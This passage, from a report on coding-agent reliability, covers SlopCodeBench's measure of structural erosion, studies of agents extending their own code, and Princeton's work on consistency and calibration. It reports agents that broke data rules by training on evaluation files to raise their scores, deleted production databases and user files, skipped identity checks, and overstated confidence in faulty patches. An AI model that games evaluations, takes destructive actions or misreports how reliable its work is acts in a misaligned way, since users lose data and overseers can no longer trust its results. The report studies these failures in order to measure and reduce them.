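The three controls would do even less about design flaws. The agent in the shop example could have read the whole project, stayed within its permissions and listed its changes honestly, and still put the address columns in the wrong table. Al Hasan and Biswas argue that compiling and passing unit tests are no longer enough to validate an agent's work, but the extra checks they propose mostly concern unauthorized changes and false claims. Finding design flaws requires looking at how the code holds up as features are added, which the SlopCodeBench experiments do directly.

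## SlopCodeBench: how agents damage the structure of their own code

Most coding benchmarks give an agent a single task in a project that people wrote, then test the result. As *SWE-CI* (2026) points out, a brittle fix and a clean one can pass the same tests, and the difference shows only when someone has to change the code again. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) therefore has agents write programs from scratch and then extend them several times. "Slop" is slang for bulky, low-quality AI output.

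The benchmark has 36 problems, each divided into three to eight checkpoints, for a total of 196 checkpoints. At the first checkpoint, the agent gets a written specification and an empty folder. At each later checkpoint, it gets a new specification and the folder containing its earlier work, but not the earlier conversation, so it has to work out its old design from the code. The specifications describe only what the program must accept and produce, and the agent chooses the functions, files and data structures. The agent never sees the tests or their results, because it could infer a suitable design from them.

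### The code-search problem

One problem asks for a code search tool. At checkpoint 1, the tool searches only Python files, for exact text or simple text patterns. Both of these simplified designs would work.

```
Design 1, with Python built in:
    for each file ending in ".py":
        for each rule:
            search the text
            print the match, with language "python"

Design 2, with a separate list of languages:
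    languages = { ".py": "python" }
    for each file whose ending is in the list:
        for each rule that applies to its language:
            search the text
            print the match, with the language from the list
```

Checkpoint 2 adds JavaScript and C++, and rules that apply only to certain languages. Design 2 needs little more than new entries in its list. With design 1, the agent has to find and change every line that assumes Python.

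Checkpoint 3 adds patterns that depend on the structure of the code. For example, the pattern `print($X)` has to find every call to `print` and record what is between the brackets. Plain text search isn't reliable enough for this, so the tool needs a parser for each language to turn the code into a tree. Checkpoint 4 adds rules that select parts of the tree and fix them automatically, and checkpoint 5 adds Go, Rust and Java. The finished tool handles six languages and four kinds of rule. An agent that writes a separate branch for every combination could end up with 24 branches, while one that keeps languages and rules separate could manage with ten parts, one for each language and one for each kind of rule.

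Whether a design is good depends partly on future requirements, and the agent can't know at checkpoint 1 that more languages are coming. One hint is that each rule already has a list of languages, which may contain only "python" for now. But if no other language ever came, a separate list might be the kind of needless abstraction some users complained about in their failure reports.

### Measuring structural erosion

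Orlanski and colleagues noticed that agents tend to add new logic to an existing function instead of creating a new one. In one solution to the code-search problem, a single function had grown to 117 lines by the last checkpoint, with branches for every kind of rule inside one loop.

To measure this, they start from cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function. It is roughly one plus the number of decisions, such as "if" statements and loops. A function with no decisions has a complexity of 1, and one with two "if" statements has a complexity of 3. Each function f then gets a complexity mass:

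mass(f) = complexity(f) × √(lines of code in f)

The square root makes length count for less than branching. Structural erosion is the share of the program's total mass that sits in functions with a complexity above 10:

erosion = (mass of functions with complexity above 10) ÷ (mass of all functions)

Suppose a program has one large function with complexity 12 and 36 lines, and five small ones with complexity 3 and 16 lines each. An agent then adds a feature by patching the large function.

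| | Before the patch | After the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Large function | complexity 12, 36 lines | complexity 20, 64 lines |
| Mass of the large function | 12 × 6 = 72 | 20 × 8 = 160 |
| Mass of the five small functions | 5 × (3 × 4) = 60 | 60 |
| Erosion | 72 ÷ 132 = 0.55 | 160 ÷ 220 = 0.73 |

If the agent had split the same eight decisions and 28 lines between two new functions, erosion would have fallen to about 0.43.

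An extreme case comes from Claude Opus 4.7's solution to "forge", a problem about managing computing resources. The program's main function grew from 38 lines and complexity 13 at the first checkpoint to 240 lines and complexity 92 at the eighth. The first version used a standard Python library to read the user's options. By the end, the agent had replaced it with a handwritten loop that gave each of seven options its own pair of almost identical branches, although one short helper function could have handled all seven options.

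A second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable used only once. Code can become more verbose without becoming more eroded, for instance if an agent copies a small function ten times.

### Results

A checkpoint counts as strictly solved only if the program passes all its tests, including those from earlier checkpoints. It counts as solved in isolation if the program passes the tests for the new specification, and as core-solved if the program passes the tests for behaviour that the specification explicitly states or shows. GPT-5.5 strictly solved 14.8% of checkpoints, the highest rate among the 15 models in the paper. No agent solved any problem from start to finish.

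Snorkel AI, which supports the project, runs a leaderboard called *SlopCode Bench* that includes newer models. GPT-6 Astra leads with a strict rate of 16.3%, or 32 checkpoints, compared with 29 for GPT-5.5. The leaderboard has no results yet for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. It also doesn't report how many complete problems each model solved, so it is unclear whether any newer model has solved one.

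| Model | Strict | Isolated | Core | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 20.9% | 67.3% | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14.3% | 32.1% | 70.9% | 0.66 |
| GPT-6 Astra, highest effort listed | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium effort | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, highest effort listed | 12.8% | 27.6% | 71.9% | 0.50 |

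The strict rates are low partly because the scoring is harsh. If a program mishandles one unusual input at checkpoint 2 and the agent never fixes it, that checkpoint and every later one fail. The strict rate therefore mostly reflects missed details and is a poor measure of structure.

Structural quality declined more steadily. Erosion rose in 77% of trajectories (complete runs by one agent through a problem), and verbosity rose in 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions in a program grew from 3.6 to 23.7. The average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled from the start to the end of a problem, although later specifications may also have been harder.

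Newer models have not clearly reduced erosion. GPT-6 Astra's code was more eroded than GPT-5.5's, even though it solved slightly more checkpoints. More reasoning seems to help. Opus 5.5's erosion fell from 0.70 to 0.50 at the higher reasoning setting, but the cost per checkpoint rose from $0.99 to $4.17 and the strict rate did not improve.

### Comparison with human repositories

Orlanski and colleagues calculated the same measures for 473 Python repositories, from hobby projects to major frameworks. The agents' programs had an average erosion of 0.68, twice the 0.34 average for the latest versions of the repositories, and were 2.3 times as verbose. Erosion rose over time in 53% of the human repositories.

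The comparison is probably unfair to the agents in some ways. The repositories are projects that people still maintain, and many badly structured projects are abandoned early. The agents' programs were also new and small, so a single complex function could make up much of the total mass. A fairer test would have people solve the same 36 problems.

The instructions matter too. In the main experiment, the prompt told agents to satisfy the specification completely and added, "That is all you need to do." Orlanski and colleagues also tried an "anti-slop" prompt that warned against oversized functions and other bad habits, and a "plan-first" prompt that required a plan before any code. GPT-5.5's results show the trade-off.

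| Prompt | Strict | Core | Erosion | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve only | 14.8% | 66.8% | 0.49 | $1.51 |
| Anti-slop | 9.2% | 63.3% | 0.21 | $1.68 |
| Plan-first | 8.2% | 67.3% | 0.29 | $1.61 |

With either quality prompt, GPT-5.5's average erosion was below the human average of 0.34, so the finding that agent code is twice as eroded as human code applies to agents that weren't asked to keep their code tidy. But the prompts mainly improved the initial code. On average, quality then declined about as fast as it did without them, by roughly 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. Only GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt ended with better code than it started with.

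The prompts also lowered the average strict rate across the three models tested. Attending to style may have caused this drop, but some of it could be chance, because one early mistake can cause failures at several checkpoints. The core rate changed much less.

Evidence from real projects since agents became common is less dramatic. Orlanski and colleagues could compare changes made before and after January 2024 in 321 of the repositories. Erosion was higher afterwards in 59% of them, but the median increase was only 0.014. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) cites large studies of GitHub that found more duplicated code and more frequent rewriting as AI assistants spread. We can't tell from these trends how much of the change AI caused, because the projects and their developers changed over the same period.

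### How gradual decline could cause a rare break

Structural erosion occurs in about three out of four trajectories, and adding one more branch to an already complex function does little immediate harm. It is therefore not itself a rare catastrophic failure, and it belongs in the same discussion as deleted databases only if it makes a serious failure more likely later.

Structural damage could make a single mistake affect more of the program. If one function handles every kind of search, a mistake in adding a new kind can stop all of them. If seven options each have their own copy of the same code, an agent may correct six copies and miss the seventh, and the error appears only when a customer uses that option.

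Suppose an agent puts every new feature into the same function. The chance of a serious break is 1 in 10,000 for the first feature, 2 in 10,000 for the second, and so on, because each addition can disturb everything already there. Over 50 features, the chance of at least one serious break is about 12%. If each feature had its own function and the risk stayed at 1 in 10,000, the chance would be about 0.5%. These numbers are invented, but they show why the danger could be hard to see, since even the fiftieth addition would go well 99.5% of the time.

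A break that takes a long time to fix can also come from a requirement that the design can't meet. The online shop's address columns added only a few extra days of work for its team until the tax report required a redesign, which would take weeks.

The available data give little support to the idea that erosion predicts failure. Orlanski and colleagues checked whether a program's erosion at one checkpoint predicted its pass rate at the next, and found a correlation of almost zero (−0.018). The number of lines in the program was a better predictor (−0.212). Erosion correlated weakly with the cost of the next checkpoint (0.167), but program size was again the better predictor (0.502).

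This result doesn't rule out rare breaks, because an average pass rate would hide them and the benchmark programs had no customers or valuable data to lose. But the link between eroded code and serious loss is still a hypothesis, and nobody has measured how often one leads to the other.

### What the erosion score leaves out

The weak correlation may also mean that erosion is a poor proxy for bad structure. One problem is the cutoff at 10. If the large function in the earlier example had a complexity of 10, the program's erosion would be zero. Adding one more "if" would raise it to about 0.52, even though the code would be barely harder to change. Orlanski and colleagues tried other cutoffs and ways of counting size, but none predicted the next pass rate well.

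An agent can also lower its erosion score by making a program harder to follow. In a post about an earlier version of the benchmark, Orlanski describes Opus 4.6 as copying code and spreading it around, while GPT-5.3 Codex built too many layers of abstraction. Ten small functions that do little except call the next one would add no erosion, but a developer would have to read all ten to make a change.

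The erosion score's most serious gap is that it doesn't measure damage to the data model. The shop's agent could have added its address columns with a few simple lines, and erosion would have stayed the same or even fallen. The score covers only one kind of structural damage, which may not be the kind that takes the most work to fix. It is most useful for showing that agents keep adding to functions that are already too large.

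### Experiments that swap the earlier author

A more direct way to measure damage is to give an agent the same task on human code and on agent code. Patel and colleagues did this with 1,377 tasks from four existing benchmarks. They removed the bodies of certain functions, had an agent write them again, and checked that the project's existing tests passed. The agent then attempted the original benchmark task on both its own version and the human version.

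Agents usually did worse on code written by agents. The model GLM 4.7 had the largest drop, from 45.2% to 32.0% of tasks solved on one set of professional projects. Averaged over four models, the drop was about 4 percentage points for bug fixes and 8 for refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does). Exceptions included small gains for GPT-5 on two of the benchmarks.

Complexity did not explain the difference. A better sign that agent code would fail where human code succeeded was a subtle change in how it handled bad input or errors. For example, the agent's code might return an empty value where the human code would stop with an error, and later code could then continue with missing data. When only one version of a task succeeded, such a change raised the odds that it was the human one by a factor of 1.83. An AI judge could trace the later failure directly to the change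 in only about a fifth of the cases it examined, so most of the gap remains unexplained.

In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used longer sequences and newer models. They took 100 series of three real changes from 50 Python projects. Agents made the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' earlier work and once from their own. When they started from their own work, their success rate on the new tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower. The share of tasks they solved with all earlier tests also passing fell from 33.6% to 19.6%.

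The cause was mostly ordinary errors the agent had already made. In 68% of cases, the agent's own code was failing tests from earlier tasks before the next task began. The agent could not see those tests, and it almost never repaired the faults. When the earlier tests still passed, agents did about as well on their own code as on the developers' code. None of the structural properties that Pan and colleagues measured predicted when an agent's earlier code would hinder its later work.

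One of their examples comes closer to hidden structural damage. An agent had to make a scheduling library work with Python 3. The developer had defined the missing names once for the whole file, but the agent fixed only the lines that the current task used. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next. Later code from the project's history relied on the shared definitions, and 8 of 10 tests then failed in the agent's version. The example exaggerates the danger somewhat, because the people who wrote that later code were working from the developer's version. In a real project, they would have been building on the agent's version and would probably have noticed the missing names immediately.

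Both experiments suggest that untidy code matters less to the next agent than code that behaves wrongly, but neither really tests architecture. Patel and colleagues let agents fill in functions whose names and inputs people had already chosen. In the study by Pan and colleagues, the typical developer change was 17 lines in a single file. SlopCodeBench leaves the architecture to the agent, but has no human version of the same program for comparison. An experiment that compared human and agent architecture would need people and agents to build the same programs from scratch, and then the same agent to extend both sets.

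It would also need to run for longer. The gap that Pan and colleagues measured grew from 4.0 percentage points at the second change to 7.2 at the third. *EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 agents tasks with many rounds of requests. By the fifth round, the overall pass rate was less than half the first-round rate. Scoring stops after a failure, so early mistakes account for some of this decline, as they do in SlopCodeBench.

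Newer models also have trouble matching the style of existing projects. On Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, which includes work that has to follow a project's conventions, Opus 5.5 solved 61.8% of tasks by the basic standard and 39.3% by a stricter one called "tasteful".

### Proof: a design that needed a rewrite

The document editor Proof is an example of a serious structural failure. Every, a media and software company, built it largely with coding agents and launched it in March 2026. Users had created more than 4,000 documents when the app began crashing repeatedly, and some of them could not open important work. In Every's *When Your Vibe Coded App Goes Viral—And Then Goes Down* (2026), Proof's developer describes watching yet another Codex agent try to get the server running again at four in the morning.

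The fault was in the part of Proof that lets several people edit a document at once. According to Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026), several parts of the program could each change what counted as the current document. These included database rows, tables derived from them, repair routines and the live document in the editor. If these disagreed, a repair routine could treat an old copy as correct and overwrite newer text. This caused crashes, duplicate documents and inconsistent data.

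Another patch would not have been enough, because it would have left the competing versions in place. Everyone concluded that the system needed a new architecture with a single authority for each document. For instance, the live document could hold the official text, and the program could derive every other copy from it. Senior engineers produced two rewrites along these lines.

This counts as architectural damage because later code depended on a data model that could not support it. Every has not published a record showing which agent added each competing version, or whether a person asked for it. Heavy use after the launch exposed the problem sooner than light use would have. The case shows that an agent-built design can force a rewrite, but not how often this happens.

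A failure in the music app Zabriskie followed a similar course but did much less damage. In *The Feature That Has Never Worked*, Meiklejohn (2026) describes how agents adding concerts to the app's database checked for duplicates by comparing venue names exactly, so "St. Augustine Amphitheatre" and "The St. Augustine Amphitheatre" counted as different venues. The database had no rule against storing the same concert twice, and 288 duplicates built up over several weeks.

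Nobody noticed the duplicates until a concert on 3 April 2026, when the app marked a duplicate as live instead of the real event, so people who had signed up received no notification. Meiklejohn's agent wrote a change that deleted the duplicates and added a rule to prevent new ones. The damage had built up gradually and caused a sudden failure, but the repair was simple because no important data was lost.

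### Whether cheap rewriting solves the problem

If agents can rewrite a program quickly, poor structure may matter less than it used to. jedi.be's *The New Engineering Paradigm* describes a rewrite after a year as normal progress from prototype to product, since people evidently want software that lasts that long. Careful architecture is also wasted on a program that nobody uses.

Rewriting has become cheaper. The most expensive model on the SlopCodeBench leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.1, cost $7.91 per checkpoint, so rebuilding an eight-checkpoint program from scratch would cost around $63. Agents are also getting better at larger rewrites. Every gave several models the faulty Proof code and scored their new designs out of 100. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 33.5, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 63, and Claude Fable 5 scored 91. The two human engineers scored 89 and 96. The improvement from 33.5 to 91 is large,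 but small differences mean little because Every published only one run per model and gave the models different follow-up instructions.

This weakens the case for worrying about crowded functions, because a team that can replace a tangled program for a few hundred dollars has less reason to keep it tidy. But the team must be able to tell whether the replacement works, which is hard. In Every's evaluation, models often chose the right basic design but lost points by dropping fixes that earlier incidents had made necessary. A live program contains many such fixes, and the original specification may mention none of them.

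Rewriting code also can't undo losses that have already happened. Proof's users lost access to their documents during the crashes, and new code could not restore the shop's overwritten addresses. Teams that rely on easy rewrites should therefore still have a person check the data model early, especially which records the program keeps and which it overwrites.

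## The Princeton study of whether agents behave consistently and predictably

Every gave each model only one attempt at redesigning Proof, so nobody knows whether Claude Fable 5 would score 91 again. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University ran 15 models several times on the same tasks to measure how much an agent's results change between runs and whether the agent can predict its own failures.

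### Four dimensions of reliability

Their definition of reliability comes from aviation, nuclear power and other industries in which a failure can kill people. It has four dimensions.

| Dimension | Question | A coding agent that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same result when it repeats a task? | It fixes a bug on Monday and fails to fix the same bug on Tuesday |
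| Robustness | Does it still succeed if the wording, data format or tools change slightly? | It fails because a service returns dates in a new format |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence show when it is likely to fail? | It is 95% sure of a patch that breaks the login page |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how much harm does it do? | It deletes a production database while cleaning up after a test |

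All four are separate from accuracy, the share of tasks an agent completes. Suppose one agent fails in 10% of its tasks, and every failure involves changing a database's structure. Another fails in only 1% of its tasks, but the failures could occur in any task. Over 1,000 tasks, a team using the first agent can catch all 100 failures by checking the 100 database changes, or give those changes to a person instead. A team using the second agent has to check all 1,000 tasks to be sure of catching ten failures.

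### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Let p be the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at one task. Its outcome consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²

and the agent's overall figure is the average across tasks. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, the lowest possible value. At p = 0.8 the score is 0.36, and at p = 1 it is 1. An agent that always fails also scores 1, because its results never change. The least accurate agent on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* completed 16.7% of its tasks, yet its outcome consistency of 0.80 was higher than that of ten of the other 14.

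The first version of the study mistakenly gave every task with mixed results a score of zero, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five got 0 instead of 0.36. Several readers noticed the error, and the corrected scores range from 0.55 to 0.87.

Two other common measures are the chance of succeeding at least once in k tries (pass@k) and the chance of succeeding in all k (pass^k). If an agent has a 90% chance of success on each independent try, it is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight tries, but its chance of succeeding in all eight is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. The table compares this agent with one that always completes the same 90% of tasks and always fails the rest.

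| | 90% chance on every task | Same 90% of tasks every time |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| At least one success in eight tries | Over 99.99% | 90% |
| Eight successes in a row | 43% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1 |

A developer who can test several patches and keep a good one may prefer the first agent. But an agent working on a live database can't count on another try, because a bad first attempt may destroy the data.

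High consistency helps a team only if the team can recognize the tasks on which the agent fails. In a benchmark, the team can look at earlier runs, but most real tasks are new, so it has to judge from the type of task or the agent's confidence.

### Calibration and discrimination

An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate, so that it is right 80% of the time when it says it is 80% confident. Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to successes than to failures.

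Suppose two agents each write 100 patches, of which 70 work. Agent X gives every patch 70% confidence. Agent Y gives 60 patches 90% confidence, of which 54 work, and the other 40 patches 40% confidence, of which 16 work. Both agents are perfectly calibrated. But a reviewer with time to check only 40 patches would have to pick X's at random, and would find about 12 of the 30 faulty ones. With Y, the reviewer could check the 40 low-confidence patches and find 24.

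The usual measure of discrimination, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher confidence estimate than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. Agent X scores 0.5, the same as guessing, and Y scores 0.79. If Y lowered all its estimates by 30 points, it would be badly calibrated, but the reviewer would still know which 40 patches to check.

Rabanser and colleagues base their overall predictability score on the Brier score, which reflects both qualities. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. They subtract it from 1 so that higher is better, which gives X 0.79 and Y 0.85.

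### The tests and their results

The 15 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released between March 2024 and May 2026. Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web or reading a spreadsheet. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer requests for a simulated airline. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys, so the team used only the other 26.

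Each model attempted every task five times. To test robustness, the team had GPT-4o write five rewordings of each task, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. In separate runs, they either gave each tool call a 20% chance of a fault or changed field names and date formats. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They found that agents could get GAIA's answers from a file in their own folder or from copies on the web, and blocked those routes for the final version.

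Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and close to zero on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Most agents coped well with failing tools, but several did noticeably worse on GAIA when the team just reworded the request.

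Calibration improved clearly, especially in Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench, although most models' confidence there was still almost no help in telling completed tasks from failed ones. On GAIA, discrimination stagnated, and in some of the newest models it got worse. The most accurate agent on Princeton's tracker completed 80% of its tasks but had an AUROC of only 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. Recent models broke fewer rules, but wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation on τ-bench.

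The small gain in reliability is partly due to the scale. Overall reliability on the tracker ranges from 0.69 to 0.87, so even the least reliable agent had little room to improve. The most reliable agent's shortfall from a perfect score is 58% smaller than the least reliable agent's, and its share of failed tasks is 70% smaller. By this measure, reliability still improves less than accuracy, but the gap is smaller than in the raw scores.

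In *New Paper*, an essay on the first version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that slower progress isn't necessarily slow. Extending the trend in a straight line would bring agents to perfect reliability in about three years. They doubt this will happen, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

### Why safety is not in the overall score

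Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall reliability score, but leave out safety so that the average doesn't hide rare disasters. One agent on the tracker broke a rule in about 6% of tasks, with an average severity of about half the maximum, and still got a safety score of 0.97. Including safety as a fourth equal part would have raised its overall score from 0.86 to 0.89.

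The safety score also gives little weight to disasters. A violation counts as 0.25, 0.5 or 1 depending on its severity, so the worst action counts the same as four minor ones. In the earlier example of agent A, deleting the database did as much damage as 10,000 ordinary failures. A team that cares about such losses should look at the individual violations. Similarly, the 2026 framework in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* keeps all the measures separate and has companies set a minimum for each before testing begins.

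### Why identical runs differ

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. At temperature zero the software always picks the most likely token, so the same request should give the same answer every time, but in practice the answers often differ.

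Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of a calculation can change its result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A model's server processes requests from many users in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which it adds numbers. The answer to one request can therefore depend on how busy the server is. The differences are usually tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely.

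A difference of one token can change whether an agent succeeds. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero. The task was to add a method to the code that splits long lists into pages in Django, a web framework. The first 93 tokens were identical, but then one agent planned to search for the relevant class and the other planned to check the source code. The first agent searched a single file, put the new method in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched a whole folder, read more of the code and solved the task.

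The surroundings can vary too, for instance if a website changes or a command times out.

Server software can avoid the rounding problem by always adding numbers in the same order, though this slows it down. A fixed order would help an investigator replay a failure such as the PocketOS deletion. It wouldn't make the agent safe, because the agent would repeat the same mistake whenever the situation was identical and could still make a mistake on a slightly different request. Temperature zero can also make an agent less capable. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero.

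### Repeated runs of coding agents

GAIA and τ-bench don't test software engineering, but other researchers have run agents repeatedly on the same coding tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. An agent's score on the whole benchmark differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst runs, so an apparent improvement of two or three points may be due to chance. Results for individual tasks varied far more.

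| Model | Average per try | At least once in five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

Much newer models show the same pattern. On *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of difficult tasks in unfamiliar code, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit in 26.6% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 23.4%. Opus 5.5 also earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for Astra. But Astra earned full credit in all five runs on 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Opus 5.5, so Astra may be the better choice for a developer who has only one attempt.

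Claude Fable 5.1's average score on that benchmark barely changed between runs, but its results on individual tasks varied more than any other model's. Better results on some tasks offset worse results on others, so a company that tracked only the average would think the agent was very consistent.

Some agents are more repeatable. In *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (2026), Opus 4.7 scored 42 on every repeat of one coding task at the "xHigh" reasoning setting, while Opus 4.6, at a lower setting, scored between 38 and 42. One task isn't enough to show that the newer model is consistent in general.

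There is some evidence that models that behave more consistently on one kind of work also do so on another. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) ranked four models by how much their behaviour varied and found the same order for answering questions and for fixing code. With only four models, two unrelated rankings would match by chance about one time in 24.

The software around the model can matter as much as the model. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Luna solved one engineering problem in all five attempts when it wrote the code in one pass, but failed all five when it worked inside an agent program called OpenHands. Rabanser and colleagues used only one agent program for each benchmark. They plan to test Claude Code and Codex, which could give quite different results.

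Coding agents have also judged their own work poorly. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), models reviewed finished patches for 100 difficult tasks and estimated the chance that each was correct. GPT-5.2 Codex estimated an average 73% chance for patches written by the same model, but only 35% worked. Its estimates distinguished working patches from faulty ones with an AUROC of 0.58, which could be no better than guessing given the small sample.

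Asking the reviewer to look for bugs sometimes helped. One failed patch was supposed to make a book identifier appear in search results. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The reviewer told to look for bugs found that another function would still leave the identifier out, and gave the patch a 25% chance. But for GPT-5.2 Codex, the instruction lowered confidence in good and bad patches about equally. This improved calibration but didn't help a person choose which patches to check.

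*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) describes a better method, which compares each attempt with a record of past ones and reached an AUROC of 0.775 to 0.846 on SWE-bench Verified. That is about as good as agent Y, which still gave 90% confidence to 6 of its 30 faulty patches.

### What five runs can miss

If a task ends in disaster once in 1,000 runs, five runs have a 0.5% chance of including a disaster. The disasters would also hardly affect outcome consistency, which would be 0.996. The 191 tasks in the two benchmarks give 955 ordinary runs per model. Even if none of those runs ended in disaster, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the disaster rate at about 0.3%, several times the rate at which OpenAI's monitor flagged severe behaviour by GPT-6 Astra.

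Running agents more times reveals rarer behaviour. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had three coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, running each agent 52 times with each of two models. In 10 of the 312 runs, the agent broke the rules about data, for instance by training on the file reserved for evaluation. At that average rate, a batch of five runs would include at least one violation only about 15% of the time.

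Those ten runs included the seven highest scores, so someone who ran an agent several times and kept the highest-scoring result would tend to choose a rule-breaking one whenever it appeared. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka recommend rejecting rule-breaking results before comparing scores.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge a further weakness in the Princeton safety results. A language model, GPT-4o, judges whether an agent broke a rule and how serious the violation was. It works from a transcript of the agent's work, so it can miss harm that the transcript doesn't show. If the PocketOS agent's transcript never mentioned that the volume held production data, a model judging it might have graded the deletion as a minor staging mistake.

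Rabanser and colleagues argue that their measures could have given early warning of the Replit deletion, because tests would have shown severe errors or revealed that rewording weakened the ban on deleting data. This is possible, but only if the tests had included a database the agent could delete and enough runs for a deletion to occur. On τ-bench, for example, a customer-service agent can cancel the wrong booking but has no cloud storage to wipe.

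### Whether better models make reliability redundant

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability should be measured separately from accuracy, because two imperfect models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. One objection is that developers should simply make models more capable, since a model that completed every task would be perfectly consistent and could truthfully state 100% confidence each time. Rabanser and colleagues accept this logic only at or very near perfect accuracy, which current models are far from reaching on realistic work. They also expect researchers to keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve.

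Results from November 2026 support them on difficult tasks. Claude Fable 5.2, the best model on *sudo L7* (2026), a test of senior-level engineering work, passed 52.2% of its attempts. Models can also be inconsistent on easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tested 18 models on elementary questions. Given several tries, they could solve nearly all of the questions, but many of their answers changed between tries or after small changes to the question. Most of these problems involved images, which matter less in programming.

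Still, capability helps with consistency. The four most accurate agents on Princeton's tracker also have the four highest scores for outcome consistency, partly because an agent that succeeds at nearly everything has few chances to be inconsistent.

How accurate an agent needs to be depends on how much harm a failure would do. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that unsupervised agents in high-stakes work need a success rate between 99.9% and 99.999%, and doubt that language models are on course to reach it. For the fifty developers, that range means between ten failures in each period of 10,000 tasks and one failure every ten periods.

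Even perfect accuracy would rule out harm only if the graders checked for every kind of harm. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check. The customer happens to be genuine, so the task counts as a success, but a thief with a guessed booking number could exploit the same shortcut. A coding agent can likewise fix the bug it was given but delete a colleague's uncommitted work, and a benchmark that tests only the fix would count this as a success.

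## Tests: why a patch can pass them and still do damage

Developers often rely on automated tests to decide whether to keep an agent's work. Each test runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected output. Here is one for a shop that takes 10% off orders over $100.

```
check that checkout_price(200) = 180
```

If a test of a $200 order passes, the program priced that order correctly, provided the test's expected price is right. The result doesn't cover an order of $100.01. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, therefore call a patch (a set of code changes) "plausible" if it passes a given set of tests. A correct patch has to behave as intended on everything the program should handle.

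Tests also don't cover the commands an agent runs while writing a program. No test of Matt Shumer's code could have saved the files that GPT-5.6 Sol deleted during a cleanup. Tests can prevent sudden destruction mainly when the dangerous step is in the code, such as a cleanup job that runs every night.

### A pricing rule in two places

Suppose the shop's developer asks an agent to show the discounted price in the shopping cart. The agent copies the discount rule into the cart module instead of calling the checkout's pricing function.

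```
Checkout:  if total > 100: price = total × 0.90
Cart:      if total > 100: price = total × 0.90
```

The agent adds a test of the cart with a $200 order. Both tests pass, and the two modules give the same price for every possible order.

Two months later, the shop raises the threshold to $150. Another agent finds the rule in the checkout and changes it there. Both tests still pass, because a $200 order gets the discount under either rule. But a customer with $120 of goods now sees a price of $108 in the cart and pays $120 at the checkout.

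More tests of the same kind might not have helped. A cart test with a $120 order would also have passed, because both the cart and the test still use the old rule. To catch the error, a test would have to compare the cart's price with the checkout's. Merging the two copies of the rule is easy now, but it will be harder if later features add more copies for invoices, refunds and emails.

### Would maintainers merge the patches?

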